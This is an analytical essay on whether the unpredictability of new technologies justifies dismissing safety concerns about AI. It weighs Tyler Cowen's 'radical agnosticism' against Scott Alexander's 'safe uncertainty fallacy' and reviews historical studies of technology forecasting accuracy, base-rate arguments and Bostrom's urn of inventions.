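# Does the Unpredictability of a New Technology Justify Rejecting Safety Concerns About It?

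## The objection and the three conclusions drawn from it

People often respond to warnings about a new technology by saying that nobody can foresee how it will be used or how it will change the world, and that forecasts of harm are therefore worthless and there is no need to worry. Because this unpredictability objection is about the limits of foresight, someone can raise it against a warning about nanotechnology, gene editing or artificial intelligence (AI) without knowing much about any of them. Oddly, the objection is strongest for the technologies that many people find most alarming, because the less a technology resembles anything that came before, the harder its effects are to predict.

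The best-known recent statement of the objection is *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post by Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. He was responding to people who think that AI carries a high existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably final.

Cowen argues that when printing began, nobody had any real idea what the press would bring. He counts the scientific and industrial revolutions among its results, and also the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, though he is somewhat hesitant to blame the press for those. He says much the same about fossil fuels and fire. He thinks people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies, imperfectly, but that no one is good at predicting their medium- or long-term effects.

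Cowen then suggests why intelligent people talk themselves into alarm anyway. Destroying is easier than creating, he argues, so it is easy to tell a story in which everything ends and hard to see how a transformed world would work. Someone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will therefore grow more pessimistic the longer they go on, whatever the truth is. Long chains of argument produce an "illusion of predictability", which he thinks the ideas of Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper should correct. Hayek argued that no single mind can gather the knowledge on which a society runs, and Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats extinction by AI as a distant possibility, like every other specific future anyone could describe, and he concludes that society should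 "take the plunge".

Cowen still supports constructive work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He also gives reasons besides unpredictability for going ahead with AI. He argues that standing still is not an option, that more freely available intelligence could bring immense benefits, that waiting would favour China, and that no international agreement is on the table.

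The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accused Cowen of inferring "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen", which he called the safe uncertainty fallacy. Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, so he too thought survival more likely, but he said he would call the argument bad even if AI never did any harm.

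### The argument in steps

Cowen did not write his argument as a list of premises. In its general form, the objection goes like this:

1. Nobody can predict the uses and effects of a transformative technology.
2. So forecasts of harm from it are unjustified.
3. So concern about it is unjustified.
4. So the concern should not alter what anyone does.

Only the opening claim is about technology, and historians can check it. The three conclusions are inferences, and each needs a further assumption to follow.

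The argument that unpredictability makes forecasts of harm worthless assumes that no one can foresee harm without foreseeing a technology's particular uses and effects. If so, the same is true of benefit. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) described how badly people apply this principle in practice. In the debate over nanotechnology, enthusiasts predicted cheap solar energy, while critics predicted self-replicating devices that might eventually replace the human race. Each camp saw how uncertain the other's predictions were and played down the uncertainty of its own. Cowen does this to some extent when he writes that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which is a forecast about long-run effects that, on his account, no one can foresee.

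The step from "no justified forecast" to "no justified concern" depends on the assumption that a concern is only as justified as the forecast behind it. People who raise the objection seldom state this assumption.

The final step goes from "no justified concern" to "no change in what anyone does". Cowen does not fully accept this step, though it seems less questionable than the earlier ones. He funds alignment research, on the ground that people do constructive work to improve all their other technologies too. So a precaution can be justified as ordinary good practice, and someone can favour it without first showing how worried people should be.

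### Three conclusions

People who raise the objection may draw any of three conclusions from it: that we can be confident the technology is safe, that we should suspend judgment about whether it is, or that we should refuse to take precautions. They often shift between these conclusions, sometimes within a paragraph. An example from a kitchen shows how much the three differ.

Suppose a couple with a toddler move into an old house and find an unlabelled bottle of clear liquid under the sink. If they conclude that it's harmless, they need evidence about the liquid, such as its smell or the previous owner's word that she kept vinegar there. If they conclude only that they don't know what it is, they just have to show that the smell and colour don't settle the matter. If they conclude that they should leave it where it is, they have to consider the drawbacks and the alternatives. They might point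 out that the cupboard already locks, or that the toddler is at the top of the stairs and needs attention first.

Not knowing what is in the bottle doesn't show that it is harmless or that the couple should leave it there. Most parents would move it to a high shelf *because* they didn't know, whereas a parent who was sure it held drain cleaner might reasonably leave it in a locked cupboard. AI differs from this example in an important way, because slowing a technology may mean giving up a lot, while moving a bottle takes almost no effort. That gives people who refuse precautions a reason to argue about what would be lost, but they can't justify their refusal by pointing out how little anyone knows.

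*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint that it is usually unclear whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk are confident that the risk is negligible, or think that people should ignore it even though it isn't. Disagreement with the first view is empirical and disagreement with the second is about rational choice, so evidence that bears on one may be useless for the other.

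Cowen's post contains some support for all three conclusions. "Radical agnosticism" sounds like suspension of judgment, and the history of printing and fossil fuels is the right kind of evidence for it. His remark that all specific scenarios are "pretty unlikely" is closer to confidence, because "unlikely" is an estimate. When he says to "take the plunge", he rejects at least one large precaution, slowing down. Alexander read the whole post as an argument for confidence. A more charitable reading is that Cowen suspends judgment about how AI will turn out and defends the plunge on separate grounds. On that reading, Cowen does not commit the fallacy, but unpredictability gives much less support to going ahead. The case then depends on his predictions about China, international cooperation and a society that tries to stand still.

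### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists, following the economist Frank Knight, distinguish "risk" from "uncertainty", though the two words mean roughly the same thing in ordinary speech. Under *risk*, the person deciding knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as a roulette player does. Under *uncertainty*, the probabilities are unknown or too imprecise to be useful. Someone opening the only restaurant in a small town knows that it may thrive or close, but has no reliable odds for either.

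Hansson adds a further condition, *great uncertainty* (or *ignorance*), in which a person lacks more than the probabilities. They may not know what the options are, what could follow from them, whether to rely on the experts, or even how to value the outcomes. Hansson thinks the effects of technologies that do not exist yet mostly fall under this condition. When he wrote, nobody knew whether the nanodevices in dispute would be feasible or what they would look like if they were.

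Professional risk analysis is of little help with such cases because its practitioners developed it for well-defined dangers from familiar technologies, such as the accidental explosion of a bomb or the chance that a particular chemical causes cancer. This limitation is the best support the unpredictability objection gets from the academic literature, because for some technologies, at some stages, any probability of disaster would be made up. Hansson concludes that when specialists cannot supply probabilities, people should pay more attention to the structure and validity of the arguments, not drop the subject. He proposes tests for telling good arguments about mere possibilities from bad ones.

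It also matters whether we are ignorant of a technology's capabilities or of its applications. A *capability* is something the technology makes possible, for anyone and for any purpose. An *application* is a particular use of it. Releasing nuclear energy is a capability, and power stations, submarines and bombs are applications. Finding flaws in software is a capability that engineers can use to repair the flaws and thieves can use to exploit them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a related distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, between methods that improve what AI systems can do and the products and applications that people build on them. Cowen's historical examples are nearly all about applications and their distant consequences, while many warnings are about capabilities.

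### Forecasts and concerns

A *forecast* is a claim that something will happen, or that it has a certain chance of happening. A *concern* is a claim that something deserves attention. A parent can be concerned enough to check that the gate to the swimming pool is shut without predicting that someone will drown.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an unusually clear example of concern without a forecast. Gowers had joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was setting up. He joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and with stakes that high he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk. He did not join as an expert or because he was as worried as Tsimerman. He also calculates that if mathematicians could cut the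 probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. The calculation can be made without knowing how probable extinction is, but it assumes that the probability is at least 0.1% and that the research would reduce it, and neither is certain.

Gowers's reason for wanting the question studied would hold even if every existing forecast of an AI catastrophe were worthless. Cowen's point about the illusion of predictability would threaten that reason. If thinking harder about the far future only produces false confidence, more attention will not help and may hurt. This is a better argument than the bare claim that nobody can predict the future, but its force depends on the method of study. It counts against the nine-part arguments built from untested concepts that Cowen mocks, and much less against testing a system that already exists.

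### Cowen's position since 2023

Cowen has since changed his view of AI considerably on one point, but his position on policy has hardly changed. In *The AI Safety Movement Is Dead* (May 2024), he argued that few of the safety problems of computers or the printing press "were worked out beforehand, nor could they have been", and that the best way to make AI safe is to build systems, offer them to users and improve them along the way. This is a more careful use of unpredictability than the one in the 2023 post. His reasoning is that people learn about dangers by meeting them, so safety work has to happen during development. This assumes that the early mistakes will be survivable. In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, he warned that a government tempted to slow AI would find that America's enemies had not done the same. That summer he answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could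 stop or significantly slow AI.

Cowen has sounded less and less agnostic about extinction. In November 2023, he assured readers in *Sam Altman's Ouster and the AI Safety Debate* (Cowen, 2023) that AI is no more dangerous than other existential risks, from supervolcanoes to nuclear war. That comparison requires at least a rough estimate of the danger from AI. In February 2026, he said in a podcast interview, The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), that neither the theory that AI will kill everyone nor the theory that it will put everyone out of work was close to being true.

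Cowen has also put the burden of proof on those more worried than he is. In the 2025 year-end episode of his podcast, Conversations with Tyler, he said they should submit their arguments to peer review. He noted that market prices do not support those arguments, and that most superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, don't either. This is hard to reconcile with the view that no one can foresee those futures, because if no one can, a superforecaster's lack of worry is no better evidence than anyone else's worry. Cowen could answer that he is only holding the worried to their own standard, since they make predictions and so should pass the tests that other predictors pass. That seems a fair demand to make of forecasts, but it is harder to see why Gowers should have to meet it.

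By September 2026 Cowen was challenging people worried about AI to make predictions that someone could invest in. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that the investment advice he had heard from them was mostly bullish, such as "buy Nvidia". In his account, they expect AI to become enormously powerful and think this brings a nontrivial chance of extinction, but the expected power is what matters to an investor. He granted that it is a little embarrassing for them to look so much like optimists. If he is right about what they believe, market prices are a poor test of their beliefs.

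Cowen has mainly changed his view of what agnosticism implies. In an interview for the economics podcast EconTalk, published by the Hoover Institution (2026), he said his biggest worry was that AI will change governance in ways that are hard to predict, so the unpredictability was part of the worry. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at the AI company Google DeepMind in July, Cowen (2026) told his audience to be "broadly agnostic" about so large a change, and added, "If you're agnostic, you ought to be worried." His reason was that things feel pretty good now and can always get worse. He was talking about politics and the fate of the professional classes, not extinction, and he still thought strong AI was likely to be good on net. He had also expected a great many bad disruptions in 2023. Even so, this is nearly the reverse of his inference in the earlier post, where he treated agnosticism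 as a reason not to be impressed by the danger. He has not explained why uncertainty about institutions should worry people if uncertainty about survival should calm them.

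## How predictable new technologies have been

Cowen cites printing, fossil fuels and fire as evidence that new technologies are unpredictable, but hardly anyone left a forecast of what those would do, so there is little to check. Twentieth-century inventions are a better test because engineers, companies and newspapers wrote down what they expected from them. Several researchers have since compared such forecasts with what happened.

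### Inventions whose uses surprised people

The economist Nathan Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, from the mid-1990s, makes the best historical case that new technologies are unpredictable. It is hard to tell in advance whether an invention will work, and Rosenberg argued that even once it plainly does, people cannot tell what it will be good for.

His leading example is the laser. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, at first refused to patent it because, they said, light waves had never mattered to communications. By the end of the 1980s, laser light was carrying telephone calls under the Atlantic through glass fibres. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, and the fibre-optic cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

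Guglielmo Marconi, who invented the radio, expected his customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies that wanted to send private messages where wires could not reach. When someone proposed broadcasting to the public, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, the Sunday sermon. When Bell Labs announced the transistor in 1948, The New York Times reported it in a radio column on an inside page and suggested that it might make better hearing aids. As late as 1956, the computer pioneer Howard Aiken said it would be the most amazing coincidence he had ever encountered if a machine designed to solve differential equations turned out to suit a department store's billing.

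Rosenberg did not think these people were fools, and he doubted that their successors would do much better. He argued that prediction is difficult partly because inventions start out in a very primitive state. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and depended on 18,000 vacuum tubes working at once. In 1949, Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, saw no large market for computers. He was not far wrong about machines like ENIAC, but he failed to anticipate how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. In 1940, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences made a similar mistake about gas turbines for aircraft. It concluded that a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when existing engines weighed just over one pound per horsepower. Within a year, the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

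Many inventions are also of little use until somebody invents something else. Telephone companies had little use for the laser without optical fibre, which in the early 1960s was still too crude to carry calls. Dynamos were generating electricity in the early 1880s, but electrification did not measurably raise the productivity of American factories until about forty years later, partly because owners had to rearrange their buildings around the new source of power.

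People also find uses for an invention long after its introduction, often in fields its inventors knew nothing about. The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines. Doctors first prescribed beta blockers for two heart conditions and later for more than twenty diverse conditions, including alcoholism. Before people find these uses, they tend to see a new technology as an accessory to the old one. In the 1830s, they thought of railways as feeders for the canals, to be built where the ground was too rough to dig.

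Rosenberg thought that such cases showed "ignorance", much as Hansson uses the word, and not just "uncertainty".

Rosenberg called his evidence anecdotal and said he had deliberately chosen many of the century's most important innovations. That selection makes sense for studying how major technologies develop, but it is a poor guide to how often people foresee them. His list leaves out inventions that did roughly what everyone expected, such as the polio vaccine, and technologies that experts promised but nobody built.

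David Sarnoff, who is also on the list, was right. A Russian immigrant with little education, he predicted that radio would bring news and music into every household, and after the First World War he led the company that made this happen. But at the time, it would have taken unusual judgment to believe Sarnoff over the man who had invented the radio. A correct prediction is of little use to a government making policy if nobody can tell it from the wrong ones.

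The turbine differs from Rosenberg's other cases because everyone knew what a lighter aircraft engine would be for, and the committee was wrong about an engineering quantity. Eminent scientists can misjudge a technology's capabilities as well as its uses.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, replying to Rosenberg's paper, argued that earlier generations had plenty of imagination, but most of what they imagined was wrong. In the middle of the twentieth century, people expected space travel to be common by the 1990s and feared that central governments would use technology to control everyone. Instead, information and communication became decentralised. Mokyr compared inventions to mutations, since biologists cannot predict which mutations will occur or which will survive. He did allow for what he called negative conditional predictions. For example, if a mutation produced a 300-pound insect,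 a biologist could confidently predict that it would not live.

Rosenberg made a good forecast of his own in the same paper. At the time, economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Rosenberg pointed out that electricity had taken forty years to raise productivity and that the microprocessor was only about twenty-five years old, so the great economic benefits of the computer might still be to come. American productivity growth did speed up over the next several years. He could make this forecast without knowing which programs people would write.

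### Popper's argument that future knowledge is unpredictable

Rosenberg's cases are evidence that people often fail to foresee what a technology will do. Karl Popper, one of the two thinkers Cowen invoked, argued that in one respect they are bound to fail. Mises Wire sets out his argument in three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational methods, how knowledge will grow.
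3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper was attacking theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found the laws by which societies develop. His reason for the second step is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone could predict the content of a future discovery, they would already have made it. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. Anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of what the internet would be and how it would work would already have made the discovery.

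The physicist David Deutsch extends the argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He distinguishes *prediction*, which draws conclusions about the future from good explanations that people already have, from *prophecy*, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He argues that what happens to a civilisation depends on knowledge its members will create, and that nobody can reason from that knowledge until it exists, so any claim about how things will turn out in the long run is prophecy. People in 1900, he says, had not thought of the internet or nuclear power at all, let alone judged them unlikely. He adds that prophecy tends towards pessimism, since people can see the problems coming but not the solutions that nobody has found yet. Cowen's warning about reasoning from a blank slate is close to this.

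The second step seems right if it means that nobody can describe a discovery in full before making it, but a person can still predict that a discovery will be made without knowing what it is. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. He could not have described the manufacturing methods that kept his forecast true for decades, because engineers had not yet invented them.

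The first step is also too weak to support the conclusion. New knowledge can influence history without every feature of the future depending on it. Demographers can estimate how many seventy-year-olds there will be in 2060 because those people are already in their thirties. Many predictions about technology are about what people will do with knowledge they already have, and the argument doesn't apply to those.

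Popper insisted that a trend is not a law, and that a trend which has lasted for centuries can change within a decade. He was right, and his warning applies to any forecast that extends a past trend, including Moore's. But it doesn't tell us how often trends hold, or for how long. We can't work that out from the concept of knowledge, so we have to collect old forecasts and count how many came true.

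### Grading old forecasts

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, contains one of the most famous collections of old forecasts, a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from various scientific fields to grade each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". He counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction of something that had materialised.

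About 45% of the forecasts passed overall, with about 80% passing in computers and communication and about 50% or less in every other field. The judges gave some of their best grades to direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright thinks the forecasters did well in computing and communication because the underlying technologies were already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate in 1967 and continued to do so.

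The list also casts some doubt on Rosenberg's leading example, the laser. Two of the four best-rated forecasts mention lasers. One is about inexpensive worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", and the other is about lasers for measuring, cutting, welding and weapons. So within about a decade of the Bell lawyers' refusal, two generalists had listed many of the uses that Rosenberg later described as beyond anyone's foresight. This was more than twenty years before the first transatlantic fibre cable. They did not mention compact discs, laser printers or eye surgery.

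Kahn and Wiener were much too confident, however. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each of the 100 items had a great likelihood of success before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. They also listed "less likely" innovations separately, and still gave some of these odds of up to about five to one in favor. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser (2016) concludes that they probably expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. If so, they were wrong about half the time on things they considered nearly certain, which is worse than untrained people do on general-knowledge questions.

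Forecasts of military technology have a better record. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about what armies would have by around 2020. Their sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts within their expertise, making 637 assessments. These averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast.

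This is a striking result for forecasts made twenty or more years ahead, but Kott and Perconti used a fairly lenient standard. They counted a forecast as entirely true if someone, anywhere in the developed world, had built the system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into even experimental use. No army had to have adopted it widely, and it did not need to have changed how wars are fought. They chose this standard because adoption depends on politics and war, which they thought should be forecast separately. They also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and statements too vague to judge. Their figure is therefore good evidence that people can foresee what will be technically possible, but it is no evidence about whether they can foresee the consequences.

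The broadest of these studies is *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), by the engineer Carie Mullins of the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned it to learn how far to rely on long-range forecasts. Mullins's team collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead, and could check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

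About a third of the forecasts succeeded. For technology it was 47 out of 128, or 37%. Population forecasts did slightly better, at 41%, and forecasts about the economy did worst, at 18%. The method also mattered, as the results for the five methods with reasonably large samples show:

| Method of forecasting | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
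| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

A 1964 RAND Corporation study consisted almost entirely of expert opinion, and 16% of its forecasts succeeded. NASA's *Outlook for Space*, from the 1970s, extended quantitative trends, and 68% of its forecasts succeeded. The two documents covered different subjects, though, so the method may not account for the whole gap.

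Mullins's main conclusion is that every method does better than an uninformed guess, which by her calculation would succeed 21% of the time. Her statistics don't support this for every method. She tested whether each method did *worse* than guessing, found no significant evidence that any did, and concluded that all of them did better. But a lack of evidence that a method is worse than guessing doesn't show that it is better. Expert opinion scored below 21%, though by a margin small enough to be chance. The conclusion holds for trend analysis, models and scenarios, which beat 21% by margins unlikely to arise by luck, provided that 21% is a fair figure for guessing.

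The evidence is mixed on whether forecasts also get worse the further ahead they look. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, by Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013), analysed an earlier set of technology forecasts. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 or 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Mullins used the same 30% rule and found no such decline. In her sample, forecasts more than twenty years ahead succeeded 36% of the time, against 34% for those ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy had picked her documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may explain some of the difference. The 30% rule also allows larger errors at longer horizons, so a thirty-year forecast can be nine years out and still count as right.

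Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Like Albright, they found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most, but they could not explain why from their data.

A futurist's fame doesn't show that their predictions are accurate. In *Futurist predictions*, the blogger Dan Luu graded predictions by well-known futurists and found that about 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's were correct. Luu attributes this to Kaku's habit of treating computers, biotechnology and anything "quantum" as a cure for everything.

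### How much the grades prove

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed most of these studies, including the one Open Philanthropy commissioned, and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess computer counts. Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, so it is often hard to tell whether someone whose predictions came true half the time did well, having called them even bets, or terribly, having called them near certainties.

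Muehlhauser's most damaging point is that the studies seldom compare the forecasts with a baseline. A forecaster can get a high score by predicting easy things, such as that the world's population will keep growing for ten more years. We can't tell whether an 80% success rate in computing is impressive without knowing how an ordinary educated person in 1967 would have done on the same list, but no one tested this. Muehlhauser did not find Mullins's 21% a convincing substitute, because it assumes that events are spread evenly over 59 years, as if every forecast were equally hard.

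These doubts weaken both the case for long-range forecasting and the case against it, because they make the graded studies less reliable evidence of how well or badly people foresee technology. Muehlhauser notes that people who think such forecasting is possible tend to list a few prophets who look wise in hindsight, while people who think it is impossible list a few who look ridiculous. Rosenberg's paper is a clear example of the second kind of list. Comparisons within a study are more informative than its overall score, because they depend less on how hard the whole set of forecasts was. The more useful findings are therefore that two separate groups found forecasts about computers to be more accurate than most others, and that trend analysis outperformed expert opinion in Mullins's sample.

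### Forecasts of AI progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoids several of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, asking 169 people, including superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields, to put probabilities on 172 questions about threats to humanity. The organisers wrote questions that could be settled later and rewarded accuracy. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known, and the institute graded the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

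The participants badly underestimated AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong...?*, by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes four questions about AI's performance on tests. Three used standard benchmarks in competition mathematics, academic knowledge and understanding long texts. The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

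*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, describes two earlier surprises of this kind, in forecasting contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning. In 2021 he had professional superforecasters predict progress on two difficult benchmarks, and they greatly underestimated it. They knew this when he ran a follow-up contest for 2023, but they underestimated progress again. The AI experts were even less accurate than the superforecasters in those contests but more accurate in the tournament, so neither group is clearly better at forecasting AI progress.

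The tournament's participants made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress, so they were not simply too cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Their forecasts were further off for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster predicted that these would capture 320,000 tonnes in 2024, and the median expert predicted 600,000, but they captured about 10,000.

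The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

It is still worth thinking about the future despite this result. The mechanical rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't occur, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that nothing will change can hardly have done well on the AI benchmarks, where scores were climbing fast. And both the superforecasters and the experts were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the result is a problem both for people who trust expert judgment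 about the future of AI and for people who think no method works, because extending a line did about as well as some of the best forecasters in the world.

The tournament also asked participants to estimate longer-term dangers, including human extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between those estimates and accuracy on the short-run questions, so people who were worried about AI had predicted the following three years about as well as people who weren't. This comparison is based on only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, and the next large batch will not be settled until 2030.

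AI has since gone well beyond school olympiads, and there is plenty of evidence that it is hard to predict. But the kind of error matters. The olympiad forecasters had to name a year, so they could foresee the achievement and still be badly wrong about when it would come. Marconi, however, did not foresee broadcasting even though his own technology made it possible.

### What people foresee well and badly

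The claim that new technologies are unpredictable is best supported for particular uses and their effects on society. The mechanisms Rosenberg describes all make uses hard to foresee, and none of the graded studies shows that people have learned to foresee them. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out questions about uses and social effects. The closest measurement is Mullins's 18% for forecasts about the economy, the worst result for any subject she examined. Nobody has graded forecasts of effects as remote as those Cowen attributes to printing, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could.

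The premise is much weaker when applied to a technology's future capabilities and cost, where forecasters have often had a steady trend to work from. *Forecasting Technological Innovation* (2012) describes how researchers used past data to test different rules for extending such trends. Rules based on how much of a product people had made predicted better than rules based on how much time had passed. This suggests that the pace of improvement depends partly on how much people invest and build, which outsiders can observe.

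Even a steady trend eventually ends, and the further someone extends it, the easier it is to mistake it for something inevitable. Mark Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the American historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling. Adams derived a general law of acceleration from this, applied it to human thought, and predicted that by 2025 or earlier, progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". The trend in coal was real and measurable, but he was wrong to treat it as a law about everything else.

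Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements over whether AI will transform society depend more on this sort of judgment about history than on technical facts about AI. Two people can accept the same graph of benchmark scores, and both expect the scores to keep rising, yet disagree completely about what that means for jobs, governments or human survival. Predictions of continued technical progress have a fairly good record, at least in computing and over a few years. Predictions about the effects on society, whether hopeful or alarming, have a much poorer one. This supports Cowen's claim that no one is good at predicting the long-term effects of a technology like printing, but it does not show that people are equally bad at predicting what the technology itself will soon be able to do.

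## Whether "unpredictable" means "unlikely to do harm"

If no one can foresee a technology's long-term effects, then no one can foresee that it will be harmless. Anyone who thinks it will probably be harmless needs a further argument. Cowen didn't spell one out, so Alexander suggested three possibilities in Astral Codex Ten. Cowen may have meant that hardly anything ever threatens to kill everyone, so it would take strong evidence to show that AI does. He may have meant that extinction is only one of a great many possible futures. Or he may have meant that people should treat a danger as nonexistent until someone proves it is real.

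Alexander tested these on an imaginary case in which astronomers see an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. Nobody knows what will happen, yet hardly anyone would conclude that there is nothing to worry about. The comparison is a little unfair to Cowen, because a starship that size is plainly very powerful, while people still disagree about how powerful AI systems will be. But it does show that knowing almost nothing about the aliens doesn't make them less dangerous.

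### Base rates

A *base rate* is how often something happens in a group of similar cases, called the *reference class*. Alexander imagines someone arguing that the base rate of major inventions killing everyone is about 0%, because people have made about a hundred of them since they began farming and none has done so.

Even on its own terms, this argument doesn't imply that the chance of extinction is zero. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, Laplace's *rule of succession* estimates the chance that it will happen on the next trial as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule in effect adds two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the thing happened and one in which it didn't. For no extinctions in 100 inventions, it gives 1/102, or about 1%.

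A risk of 1% per invention adds up. On the same assumptions, there is a 9% chance that at least one of the next ten inventions will end humanity, and a 50% chance that at least one of the next hundred will. Few people believe that, and they don't have to, because Laplace's rule is based on the assumption that, before anyone had invented anything, the chance that a given invention would kill everyone was as likely to be 90% as 1%. Someone who starts out thinking that inventions are hardly ever so dangerous will end up with an estimate much lower than 1%. But much of their confidence then comes from that starting belief, and only part of it from the hundred inventions.

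The estimate also depends on the choice of reference class. Alexander answers his imaginary opponent with a different one. He says that a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and that the older species died out each time. The table applies Laplace's rule to both classes and to two other possible ones.

| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Estimate for the next case |
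|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions, including lesser ones | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Technologies that might be able to kill most people (nuclear weapons, engineered germs) | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| More intelligent successor species | 12 | 12 | 93% |

People on the web forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and say that the only way to win is not to play. Alexander agrees, though he allows that someone could give reasons for preferring one class to another. Some reasons are fairly easy to give. *Homo habilis* did not design *Homo erectus*, and some of these older species may have evolved into the newer ones rather than being wiped out. The list of major inventions is also a poor guide, because most of them, like the sewing machine, could never have killed everyone, so their safety record is little evidence about a dangerous technology.

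The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote a long reply to Cowen's post, thinks that nearly every invention of the past ten thousand years has been good and that people should build far more than they do. He also expects good things from AI of the kind that existed in 2023. But he doesn't extend this optimism to machines that think better and faster than people, because he doesn't regard them as just another tool. He may be wrong, but to show that, Cowen would have to argue about what such machines would be like, and radical agnosticism was supposed to make that kind of argument unnecessary.

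### Bostrom's urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom writes that people have not drawn a black ball so far because "we have just been lucky." He asks readers to imagine that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A bomb actually requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but this obstacle is due to physics rather than anyone's prudence.

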